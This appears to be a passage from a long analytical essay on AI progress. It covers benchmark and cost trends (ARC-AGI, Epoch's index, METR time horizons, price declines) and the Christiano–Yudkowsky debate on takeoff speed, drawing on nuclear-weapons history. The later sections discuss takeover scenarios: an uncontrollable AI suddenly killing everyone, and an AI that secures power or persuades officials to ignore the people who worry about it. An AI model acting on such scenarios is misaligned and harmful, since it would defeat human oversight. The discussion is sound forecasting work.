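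Researchers measure ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Cost is harder to pin down because it has two parts. AI models read and write text in tokens, small chunks that are usually a few letters or a short word long, and companies set their prices by the million tokens, as PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* explains. A model that reasons at length before answering uses far more tokens than one that answers at once. So, ignoring the different prices for reading and writing,

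**cost per task = price per token × tokens used on the task**

If a new model costs half as much per token but uses five times as many tokens, each task costs two and a half times as much.

### Puzzles at thousands of dollars each

The AI researcher François Chollet published a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people can do this, but ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the test, found that language models' scores rose only from 0% in 2020 to 5% in 2024. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored about 20% in September 2024. On 20 December, ARC Prize announced that OpenAI's unreleased o3 had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power.

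The size of this jump in years depends on the earlier trend. Scores rose from 0% to 5% in four years, or 1.25 points a year, and at that rate o3's lead over the 5% model equals about 57 years of progress. But if o1-preview started a new trend, scores were already rising by about 45 points a year, and o3 was about a year ahead. AI Impacts' rule of waiting for a third fast point before accepting a new trend would favour the 57-year figure. Neither trend could have continued for long, because scores cannot exceed 100%.

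ARC Prize first estimated that o3 cost about $20 a puzzle at the lower setting, which implies around $3,400 at the higher one. OpenAI had not set a price for o3, so these figures relied on the prices of other models. ARC Prize's later estimates for the higher setting ranged up to about $30,000 a puzzle. Chollet wrote that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5.

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
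|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, lower setting | December 2024 | 75.7% | $20 to $200 |
| o3 preview, higher setting | December 2024 | 87.5% | $3,000 to $30,000 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro (OpenAI) | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | February 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

At the higher setting, o3 cost at least 600 times as much as a person. A year later, GPT-5.2 Pro scored slightly better at about twice a person's cost, and two months after that, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost a tenth as much as a person. AI took about fourteen months to become cheaper than a person on these puzzles, while atomic bombs took three or four years to become cheaper than the ordinary bombing they replaced.

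Some of that improvement probably reflects familiarity with the test. ARC-AGI had become famous, and developers could train their models on its public puzzles, as OpenAI had done with o3. For several months nobody could buy the system that had set the record. The o3 that OpenAI began selling in April 2025 was a different version from the one ARC Prize had tested, and it scored only 53% at its medium setting.

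ARC Prize has since replaced the puzzles with harder ones twice. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, puts the solver in small interactive games without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best models scored under 1%. Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, "easily tops" the test according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, and Latent Space reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% by October. The test is too new to have an earlier trend to extrapolate, so this jump can't be meaningfully measured in years of progress at the previous rate.

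### A five-point record

A single benchmark can jump because developers have just learned one particular skill. To get a steadier measure, the research group Epoch AI combines results from more than three dozen benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. The version it introduced in October 2025 gives each model an ability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then looks for the values that best fit

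**expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))**

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch sets it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5.

Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the record on this index has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, up from the previous record of 169 set by GPT-6 Astra, according to Epoch's newsletter of 11 November. At 14 points a year, that five-point gain is a little over four months of progress, before we subtract the time between the two releases.

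Comparing Fable 5.2 with the trend avoids having to date the last record. The trend Epoch AI fitted in September predicted about 168 points for early November, so Fable 5.2 was six points, or about five months, ahead of the trend. Its score was at the very top of the range the fit gave as 90% likely, so roughly one record in twenty should be that high by chance.

Fable 5.2's lead over the old trend may be less than five months. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* shows that the index moved to a new statistical method on 4 November, five days before Fable 5.2 came out. Astra's score was 166 when Lee first analysed it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and it later rose to 169. If the new method raised Fable 5.2's score by the same three points, the model's lead without that increase was three points, or under three months.

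A model would have to score 140 points above the trend to count as a ten-year discontinuity on this index. The index rose 48 points in total from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5.2. A release that large is hard to imagine, as much because the index was already rising fast as because it has risen smoothly.

The released version of o3 scored 147 in April 2025, only a little over one point above the trend, or about five weeks of progress. GPT-4 had the largest lead in the index's records, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it also held first place for the longest time. It led for 50 weeks, from March 2023 until February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point. By comparison, the *Great Eastern* remained the longest ship for 41 years.

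The index does show progress speeding up. Models without long reasoning had improved by about 6 points a year. The first reasoning model to hold the record, o1-mini, was 4 points above that trend, or about eight months ahead. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was 19 points above it, or nearly three years ahead. That lead built up over 21 months in which no single release was far ahead of the one before. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that the pace rose from about 8 points a year to about 15 in April 2024, so the size and date of the acceleration depend somewhat on which models are included in the fit.

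A single index also averages abilities that don't always improve together. Lee gives Astra 170 for mathematics, a record at the time, but only 164 for software engineering, below the 167 that Claude Fable 5.1 had already scored.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. It records how long skilled people take to complete a range of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve to each system's success rate against the human time. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon. A two-hour horizon means that the system succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the system might finish them in ten minutes.

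In 2025 METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using METR's data, Epoch AI found that growth sped up by 40% in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months. *What story is Fable telling about the state of AI?* (Faster, Please!), citing the *Economist*, reports that the horizon rose from under an hour at the start of 2025 to more than a working day by June 2026. That is at least an eightfold rise, or three doublings, in about 17 months.

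A ten-year discontinuity would be enormous on this measure too. If the horizon doubles every seven months, ten years of progress would multiply it by about 145,000, moving a system from tasks that take a person one hour to tasks that take 70 working years.

Over the same period, the Epoch index rose in a straight line while METR's horizon grew exponentially. A doubling of the horizon therefore corresponds to roughly 5 to 8 index points, depending on how fast we think the horizon is growing. A six-point lead on the index may be much the same advance as a doubling of task length, even though it sounds smaller. This is one reason to measure jumps in years of progress, which come out similar on either scale.

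METR's figures get less certain as horizons lengthen, because it has few tasks long enough to test the best models. In February 2026 it estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 could do tasks of about 14.5 hours with a 50% success rate, with a range from 6 to 98 hours. A 50% success rate is a low standard for many uses, and the horizon for 80% success is several times shorter.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

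The trend in AI ability has bent upwards, while the price of reaching a given score has fallen steeply. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarise a study of five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, chess and other puzzles. The lowest cost of reaching a given score fell by an average of 47% a quarter, or about thirteenfold a year. As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* explains, the calculation covers the number of tokens each model used as well as the price per token, so it measures cost per task.

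Roodman and Bye's main example is GPQA Diamond, a doctorate-level multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology. OpenAI's o3 scored 75% for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched it in July 2026 for $0.0004, about 725 times less. The score is adjusted for guessing, so 75% means that 81% of the answers were right. This is an extreme case. Over the same period, a thirteenfold yearly fall would have cut the price by a factor of about 40 if o3 is dated to 31 January 2025, as Roodman and Bye do, or about 23 if it is dated to April, as in Epoch AI's index data. The January date was the release date of the smaller o3-mini.

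The table uses the yearly price declines that Pplware reports for other technologies. The last column, calculated from these declines, shows how large a single price drop would have to be to count as a ten-year discontinuity.

| Technology | Period | Times cheaper each year | Drop needed for a ten-year jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity, United States | 1892–1973 | 1.05 | 1.6-fold |
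| Lithium-ion batteries | 1991–2024 | 1.16 | 4.4-fold |
| Computing | 1940–2001 | 1.51 | 62-fold |
| DNA sequencing | 2001–2025 | 1.84 | 445-fold |
| A fixed AI benchmark score | 2023–2026 | 13 | 140-billion-fold |

On this trend, no plausible fall in AI prices could count as abrupt, because even a thousandfold drop overnight would equal less than three years of progress. The result changes if we track the price of the service, whether a person or an AI provides it, as we would when a new product replaces an old one. Paying a person to solve an ARC-AGI puzzle costs about $5, and that price changes slowly. If wages changed it by 2% a year, the fall to 52 cents would equal more than a century of progress. But nobody buys solutions to ARC-AGI puzzles, so this only illustrates how a sudden fall might look in a service that people do pay for.

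The price falls fastest just after a score first becomes possible. Roodman and Bye find that it falls by 66% in the first quarter, a rate of 75-fold a year, and by 32% a quarter two years later. They suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up, but they did not test this. Korzekwa's account of new technologies would also predict a fast early decline, since many easy savings remain after a first version.

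### What long tasks cost to run

A buyer who wants the best available system faces a different trend. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes how reasoning models do better when more money is spent on each problem, while the price of any level of ability already reached drops quickly. Whether the best systems get more or less expensive depends on which effect is larger.

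Toby Ord, who also wrote the account of the Manhattan Project's spending, has argued that the cost of frontier performance is rising. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises his reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, improves models mainly by getting them to think for longer and take more steps. Training is paid for once, but the extra computation adds to the cost of every task.

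In an early 2026 essay, Ord applied the argument to METR's time horizons. He divided the cost of running a system on a task at its 50% horizon by the time a person would need, which gives an hourly cost that can be compared with a wage. If this hourly cost stayed constant, a system with twice the horizon would cost twice as much per task, and so would the person it replaced. Ord found moderate evidence that the hourly cost was rising for the best systems, and that for some it was already close to a human engineer's. He concluded that the growth in horizons partly reflects growth in spending, and that practical use of AI agents (systems that work through many steps on their own) would lag further and further behind the record horizons.

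Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch replied using FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. According to gu-log, he found that the cost of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, partly because newer models need fewer tokens for the same result.

Ord and Denain can both be right, because tasks at the highest horizon are expensive when systems first complete them and cheap soon afterwards. For example, with invented numbers, this year's best system might finish a one-hour task for $10, and next year's might finish a four-hour task for $100. The hourly cost would rise from $10 to $25, as Ord fears. Meanwhile, the one-hour task might cost $1 next year on a smaller model, as Denain would predict. Ord's point matters most to people who extrapolate METR's records to predict when AI will take over long jobs, since AI could first complete such a job well before it is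 worth paying for.

The releases of late 2026 support Ord's case less than earlier releases did. Zvi reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, considerably less than the weaker Fable 5.1. OpenAI says Astra scored 72.6% on a test of computer use at about 40 minutes a task, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Neither comparison gives the full cost of a long task, because a model with cheaper tokens may write more of them, and a model could finish sooner by running on faster chips without costing less. Buyers can also pay more for speed, as the American government did in 1942. Anthropic, for example, charges twice the price to run Fable 5.2 two and a half times faster.

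Agents multiply token use because each task involves many requests. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the consulting firm Gartner that the running cost of a process built on agents could rise more than fivefold by 2028 despite more efficient models. The forecast depends on how much work companies hand over to agents, and a company that spends five times as much may be getting far more done.

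### Cheaper but weaker

The most capable AI model and the cheapest can be different models. In November 2026, Fable 5.2 led another combined ranking, while Meta released Muse Ember at $0.10 per million tokens read. Fable 5.2 costs 80 times as much per token read. PYMNTS reported the Muse Ember launch in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026. The Rundown AI reported that it passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. If an attempt with Ergo costs c, an attempt with Opus costs 10c. The cost per task passed is then c ÷ 0.65, or about 1.5c, for Ergo and 10c ÷ 0.85, or about 11.8c, for Opus, which is almost eight times as much.

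That calculation assumes failures cost nothing. Let each failure cost F, for example in an engineer's time to find and fix a mistake. Then the expected cost of a task is

**Ergo: c + 0.35F, and Opus: 10c + 0.15F**

and the two are equal when F is 45c. If an attempt with Ergo costs 10 cents, Opus is the better buy whenever a failure costs more than $4.50, which is a few minutes of an engineer's time. If failures are easy to spot, a buyer can do better by trying Ergo first and passing on only what it fails. If Opus can do everything Ergo can, this costs 4.5c per task on average and passes the same 85%. A company with good automatic tests for its software would therefore see a much larger fall in cost than a company without them.

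### What a price leaves out

All these figures are prices, and a price can fall without any fall in the cost of production. One commenter on Roodman and Bye's article pointed out that investors have covered AI companies' losses, so part of the decline may be a subsidy. The Atlantic telegraph's cartel tariffs distorted prices in the opposite direction. A thirteenfold fall each year for three years is roughly a 2,200-fold fall in total. If companies went from charging double their costs to charging a tenth of them, that would account for a factor of 20 and leave a 110-fold fall in real costs, or about 4.8-fold a year. That is still much faster than the fall for DNA sequencing, although we don't know how large the subsidy is.

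The price of running a model also need not cover the cost of training it. Training is a large expense that comes before the first use, roughly as the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge had to be paid for before the first bomb. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that the cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5 times a year since 2020, while a fixed level of ability has become cheaper to reproduce. A model that cost $1 billion to train would have to answer 2.5 trillion exam questions to bring its training cost down to $0.0004 per question. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, for training and serving customers combined.

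### Benchmarks that run out

A benchmark stops measuring progress as scores approach 100%. Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 0.2 in the index formula. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model 10 index points better scores 88%, and one 20 points better scores 98%. The second 10-point gain in ability raises the score only about a quarter as much as the first. A large jump in ability by a model already scoring 98% would barely change its score.

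Latent Space reports that Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, so that test can no longer distinguish much better models from slightly better ones. Harder benchmarks keep appearing, but each has a short history, so the index has to link them through models tested on both the old and the new ones.

Developers also train on material that resembles popular tests. Pplware reports that the price study lists this among its limitations, along with the fact that users don't always switch to the cheapest suitable model. Few customers will therefore have seen their bills for the same work fall by a factor of 13 a year.

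### Scores and paid work

So far, good test scores have overstated how useful AI models are at work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 realistic tasks from Epoch's own work, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. The verdict was that they could "not yet" replace the staff. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported in November that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of employees.

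The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that clients paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI result with a professional's work, and the score is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good. When the test came out, the best AI agent scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives newer results, which the table shows beside the same models' scores on the Epoch index.

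| Model | Epoch index | Freelance projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 15.8% |

Fable 5 was about five index points, or four months of progress, above Opus 4.8, and it completed almost twice as many projects. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 were level on the index within its margin of error, but Opus completed about a third more projects. These results are harder to compare with the original 2.5%, because the Center for AI Safety also gave the newer models better supporting software. Still, the share of paid work that AI can do may rise abruptly while the index climbs steadily, because a project with many steps is worth nothing to the client until nearly all of them succeed.

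Another commenter on Roodman and Bye's article expects the price of finished work to fall far more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, because finished work also requires retries, checks and a person to sign off the result. Suppose the model costs $2 for a task and the person's checking costs $20. A thirteenfold fall in the model's price cuts the total from $22 to $20.15, a saving of 8%. For the same reason, free fuel could not make nuclear electricity free. To make this work much cheaper, AI would have to become reliable enough that the person could check less of its output.

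## Forecasters' arguments: what the atomic bomb implies for AI takeoff speed

People who forecast AI disagree about how abruptly it will transform the world partly because they watch different measures. Some watch the growth of world output, some the abilities of the best systems, and some the power that AI gives to whoever controls it. An AI model that saves 8% on a job, because a person still has to check its work, will barely show up in economic statistics however well it scores on tests. The atomic bomb's energy, cost and strategic effect also changed at different speeds, so each group can cite something in its history.

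### Output, ability and power

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasts a fast takeoff, a breakthrough within a small group, with a slow one, an acceleration spread across the economy. To make the difference testable, he predicts that world output will double over some complete four-year period before it doubles within a single year. World output now doubles about every 25 years, or 2.8% growth a year. Doubling in four years would take 19% growth a year, so even the slow takeoff would be faster than any past growth of the world economy.

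In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explains why the speed matters. If growth builds up over years, people will see that something enormous is happening, test systems slightly below human level, and get governments involved. If takeoff is sudden, researchers have to work out beforehand how to control an advanced AI, without trial and error. Alexander adds that Christiano himself puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

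Yudkowsky rejects output as the measure. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expects economic growth to stay around 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone. He thinks regulation keeps most inventions from affecting the economy quickly. For example, scientists can design a vaccine in a day and then spend years getting permission to sell it. An AI that nobody can control doesn't need permission, so he sees no reason for a period of 19% growth to come first.

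Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI 2027 forecast, made a fuller case in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*. He thinks forecasters should care about the "point of no return", the time when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Better AI would cause both faster economic growth and the point of no return, each after its own delay, but nobody has shown that the same abilities cause both or that the delays match.

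AI might shift political power before it speeds up the whole economy, partly because of cost. To speed up the economy, AI has to do many people's jobs more cheaply than they do, but a political faction might gladly pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI adviser. Economic growth could also take longer because new products need testing and factories, whereas Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Kokotajlo adds that an AI might not need to conquer anything if it could persuade officials to keep ignoring the few people who worry about it.

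Kokotajlo uses the European empires as a historical parallel. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, although world output seemed to be on the same trend as in antiquity. A commenter replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population had grown by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, and the growth rate of the world's population had doubled. Kokotajlo agreed that this weakened his example.

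His other argument is a scenario in which a government builds an AI with human-level ability that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI quickly secures its position but is too expensive to change the economy much, and output later doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. By Christiano's definition, that is a slow takeoff. The AI might not stay expensive for long. If the price fell thirteenfold a year, as it has for fixed scores on AI benchmarks, it would drop from $10,000 to $10 in 2.7 years. Kokotajlo assumes that shortages of computing power and legal restrictions would slow things down.

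He proposes calling a takeoff slow to the extent that five conditions hold before the point of no return: smaller failures give warning, the AI systems differ from each other, the public is alarmed, many projects are competing, and the world is already changing in strange ways. These conditions are closer to what people worry about than output is. But nobody can draw a trend line through them, so we could never say how many years early a change in them came.

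### A pile of bricks and a bomb

People debating AI takeoff speed cite two events from nuclear history that are easy to confuse. One is the jump in explosive power in 1945. The other is the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942.

Yudkowsky describes Fermi's pile experiment in his 2008 essay *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*. Fermi had calculated that k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. With layer 57 in place, he had the last control rod drawn out in steps, and after each one the radiation rose and then levelled off where he had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said that this time the radiation would keep rising. With k at 1.0006, it doubled every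 two minutes until he shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

A pile with k below 1 levels off because every chain of fissions eventually dies out. Uranium always emits a few neutrons by itself, and the pile multiplies them:

**steady radiation = radiation from the uranium alone ÷ (1 − k)**

This gives a hundredfold increase at a k of 0.99 and a roughly 1,700-fold increase at 0.9994. At a k of 1, the radiation never levels off. At 1.0006, it had doubled fourteen times, an increase of about 16,000-fold, and was still rising when Fermi stopped the reaction.

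Yudkowsky suggests that AI could behave like a nuclear chain reaction once it can improve itself. If each improvement leads on average to less than one more of the same size, progress dies out, and if it leads to more than one, progress accelerates. He calls the analogy inexact, because neutrons do the same thing in every generation, while a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the website of his 2025 book with Nate Soares, says that a pile only 0.65% above k = 1 would have exploded, and that Fermi avoided this because he understood the physics in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody understands AI even a fraction as well.

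Grace distinguishes this threshold from the jump in explosive power. She adds that older explosives also worked by chain reactions, so the jump came from the change to nuclear energy, and she sees no obvious counterpart to that change in AI.

She also checked whether the way uranium piles behave could explain the jump. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until fission was discovered in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear test. Even if there had been no threshold and weapons had grown stronger gradually over those seven years, they would have made about a thousand years of progress every year. She warns that people who vaguely remember that AI is like nuclear weapons, and that nuclear weapons arrived abruptly, should not conclude that AI will too.

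Her warning is sound, and it also applies in the other direction. Evidence that the bomb's cost changed gradually doesn't weaken the argument from the pile, which depends on whether self-improving AI has a threshold like k = 1, not on the bomb's cost or power.

### Whether self-improvement has a threshold

Alexander found the comparison confusing, because an AI has no equivalent of the neutrons that escape. He imagines Elon Musk replacing his brain with a computer of equal ability and then tinkering with it forever. Musk would presumably find one improvement eventually, and then another, so in that sense any such mind is "critical". The important question is whether each improvement takes longer than the last, because the easy ones are gone, or less time, because he is now smarter.

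Economists' models of research express this with a number r, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, treat it as one of the main uncertainties. Suppose AI does all the research and is twice as productive after each doubling. Each new doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, and twice as much research gets done per month, so

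**time for the next doubling = time for the last one × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2**

If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes equally long. Above 1 they come faster and faster, and below 1 they slow down.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 25 months |
| 0.99 | 0.7% longer | 10.3 months |
| 1 | the same | 10 months |
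| 1.01 | 0.7% shorter | 9.7 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 6.3 months |

There is a threshold at r = 1, but crossing it changes little at first. Nuclear piles with neutron multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 end up in completely different states because the difference compounds over thousands of generations of neutrons. Ten doublings already improve software a thousandfold, and a 1% difference in r hardly matters over so few steps. An r well above 1 would still make progress extremely fast.

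This calculation assumes that AI does all the research. Until then, the work left to people limits the speedup. If AI does a share s of the work and takes no time over it, research speeds up by at most 1 ÷ (1 − s), which is tenfold at 90% and a hundredfold at 99%. The formula for Fermi's pile has the same form, with k in place of s, and both sides of the argument can use it. Christiano expects the share to rise over years, so people would see research get twice as fast, then four times as fast, well before it ran away. Yudkowsky doubts that a partly automated stage would last long. He says an AI that is mediocre at improving itself might come only a month, or only an hour, before one that is great at it.

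Alexander thinks Christiano has the stronger argument here. Interns already do much of the work in some laboratories but still need a professor for the hardest problems, so it is clearly possible to be able to do two thirds of research without being able to do the rest. Experience since 2021 also supports Christiano. OpenAI's Codex was already helping programmers that year, and AI has been speeding up some AI research ever since, without a sudden jump. This rules out AI going from slightly useful to very useful within a month, but it doesn't show how long AI will take to go from doing 90% of research to doing all of it.

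*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?*, an essay on these arguments, concludes that both camps expect very fast progress once AI matches people at everything, but disagree about what happens before then. On this view, self-improvement doesn't by itself imply a jump, and anyone who expects one has to explain why AI just below some level would gain almost nothing from working on itself while AI just above it would gain a great deal.

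### Why Christiano treats the bomb as an exception

Christiano has called nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule that a worse but still useful version of a technology comes first. He said in 2018 that he would be pretty persuaded of a fast takeoff if the arguments for it were anywhere near as strong as the arguments for a jump in nuclear weapons.

AI seems to lack the bomb's two special features. Nobody has found a natural gap between weak and strong AI like the one between chemical and nuclear energy. A less powerful bomb would have cost almost as much as a good one, but developers sell weak AI models at a small fraction of the price of the best, and many customers buy them.

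The essay on discontinuous progress describes the bomb somewhat differently, as a project in which many breakthroughs had to come together before anything worked. It says that without methods for simulating an implosion, the Manhattan Project would have had only useless metal. This is wrong about the uranium bomb, which needed no implosion. Its designers were confident enough in it that it was dropped on Hiroshima without a full test. The simulation method the essay names, Monte Carlo, also dates from after the war. The uranium bomb was limited by the supply of enriched uranium, which engineers could increase plant by plant. The distinction matters for AI because people can usually watch progress that depends on accumulating enough of something, while a missing insight can arrive overnight.

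### Apes, Go and other precedents

Yudkowsky's favourite precedent is human evolution rather than a technology. Chimpanzees share about 95% of our DNA and have most of the same brain parts, but they have less than 10% of our effect on the world. A fairly small change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could build nuclear reactors, although evolution had never selected for that ability. He concludes that some designs are general enough to provide many abilities at once, and that AI developers could stumble on one.

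Alexander scales this to AI research. The seven million years since our ancestors split from chimpanzees are about 1.4% of the 500 million years since complex animals appeared, and 1.4% of the history of AI research is about one year. He calls the comparison very forced.

Christiano answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, not usefulness, and a quality that nobody is optimising can leap when something else changes. Companies are trying hard to make AI useful, so they should find the easy gains early. This is a good reason to doubt the evolutionary precedent, but the bomb shows that optimisation doesn't always prevent jumps. Armies had long wanted lighter explosives, and energy per kilogram still jumped because chemical explosives could not be improved much further. Christiano's answer works only if many small improvements are available between weak and strong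 AI, as they have been so far.

In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about more recent examples. Yudkowsky said that no cryptocurrency appeared a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. He also cited AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players and broke the earlier trend in computer Go. Christiano replied that Go had been a small field in which individual programmers set the records until a large laboratory took an interest. He expected AI as a whole to attract hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars before it became dangerous, which would leave few easy ways to make sudden leaps.

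Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a disagreement they could test in advance. Alexander remarks that Christiano expects everything to grow steadily and Yudkowsky expects everything to grow steadily until we suddenly die. Eventually they found that they differed on whether an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave it about 8% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. By Bayes' rule, that should shift our odds towards Yudkowsky's view by a factor of about two, which is a modest change.

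Christiano had also guessed that revenue from AI coding tools such as Codex would start below $10 million a year and double annually, which would leave it below $160 million after four years. Growth was far faster than that. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its coding agent alone was earning at a rate of $1 billion a year, six months after its general release. Yudkowsky had said that neither stagnation nor a massive leap would surprise him much, so he can't claim this result as a success.

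### Smooth lines and sudden effects

Yudkowsky replies that steady growth on a measure can still have sudden effects, and a trend line alone can't answer this objection. Alexander illustrates it with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about the AI in the year its IQ goes from 5 to 15, and it transforms society in the year its IQ goes from 66 to 200. The growth rate never changed, so only people who already knew the right measure and the important level on it could have predicted the transformation.

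Something similar happened with language models. After the debate, one commenter showed that OpenAI's GPT models had stayed close to the existing trend on a standard test of how well a program predicts the next word. Gwern replied that nobody could tell from the test which score would make a model useful, and that a slightly better score had turned a toy into a product. Christiano answered that he was happy to predict gradual change in revenue, jobs done, or any other measure Yudkowsky would name, and that Yudkowsky had not named one.

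Christiano is right to ask for a measure, since otherwise no evidence could count against the claim that a jump will happen. But Yudkowsky and Gwern have identified a weakness in forecasts based on test scores. The share of freelance projects that AI can complete has already changed much more abruptly than AI's scores on combined benchmarks.

The commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* who wanted to measure the bomb by the time it takes to destroy each target made a similar complaint. He thinks using cost per ton of TNT is like measuring an advanced AI by its operations per second, because after 1945 one bomber that got through could cripple any city.

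His proposal is more reasonable than it sounds, because a government at war cares about time, but it doesn't produce a clean jump either. In July 1945, B-29s dropped at least 38,000 tons of conventional bombs on Japan, enough for about 18 attacks on the scale of Hiroshima. With the nine atomic bombs of 1946, the air force could in principle have destroyed nine cities in a day, but would then have had to wait for factories to make more. Atomic bombs therefore greatly increased the destruction possible in a day, but until the stockpile grew, they could destroy less in a month than conventional bombing had.

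### Four years alone with the bomb

Christiano measures strategic effect by the lead a country needs for a decisive strategic advantage. He guessed that a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would be enough and a two-year lead would not, and he thought any other technology would require a much longer lead. One commenter disagreed, arguing that an army with fighters, tanks or code-breaking four years ahead of everyone else's would also have won the Second World War.

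The United States had almost exactly the lead Christiano describes. It tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. Between those dates, the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin for nearly a year, so it is hard to find evidence that the American monopoly was decisive.

Several commenters think the American lead wasn't decisive. The United States had few bombs and slow bombers, and the Soviet army could have overrun western Europe in reply to an attack on Moscow. The Americans also couldn't have bombed much of the Soviet nuclear programme, because they didn't know where it was. A first strike with every bomb would have left the United States without any. One commenter adds that some American planners expected the Soviet Union to need 10 or 20 years to build a bomb, so they didn't know that their advantage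 was about to run out. He thinks a ten-year lead would have been decisive.

Christiano thought the United States probably could have stopped the Soviet programme but chose not to press its advantage. The mathematician John von Neumann had argued for attacking before the Soviet Union had its own bombs. Another commenter defends this view, noting that the stockpile was small partly because the government didn't intend to use it. He thinks that if the United States had kept up wartime production and kept bombs ready, a dozen dropped on capitals and centres of war production would have made any country surrender. Germany kept fighting after far heavier bombing, which is a strong reason to doubt this.

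His point about production is better. The stockpile rose from 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to 170 two years later, so a greater effort could probably have produced the large arsenal sooner. At the end of 1950 the Soviet Union had an estimated total of about five bombs, and the United States had 299. By that count, American superiority was greater after the monopoly ended than during most of it. The strategic effect, like the cost, seems to have followed factory output rather than the date of the first test.

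Participants also debated whether a lead can be decisive if its holder won't use it. One commenter suggested that killing millions of people in a war of choice was politically unacceptable in the United States, so how much a lead is worth depends on the values of whoever has it. The same four-year lead might have had very different results if Stalin had held it. Strategic effect is therefore a poor measure of a technology alone.

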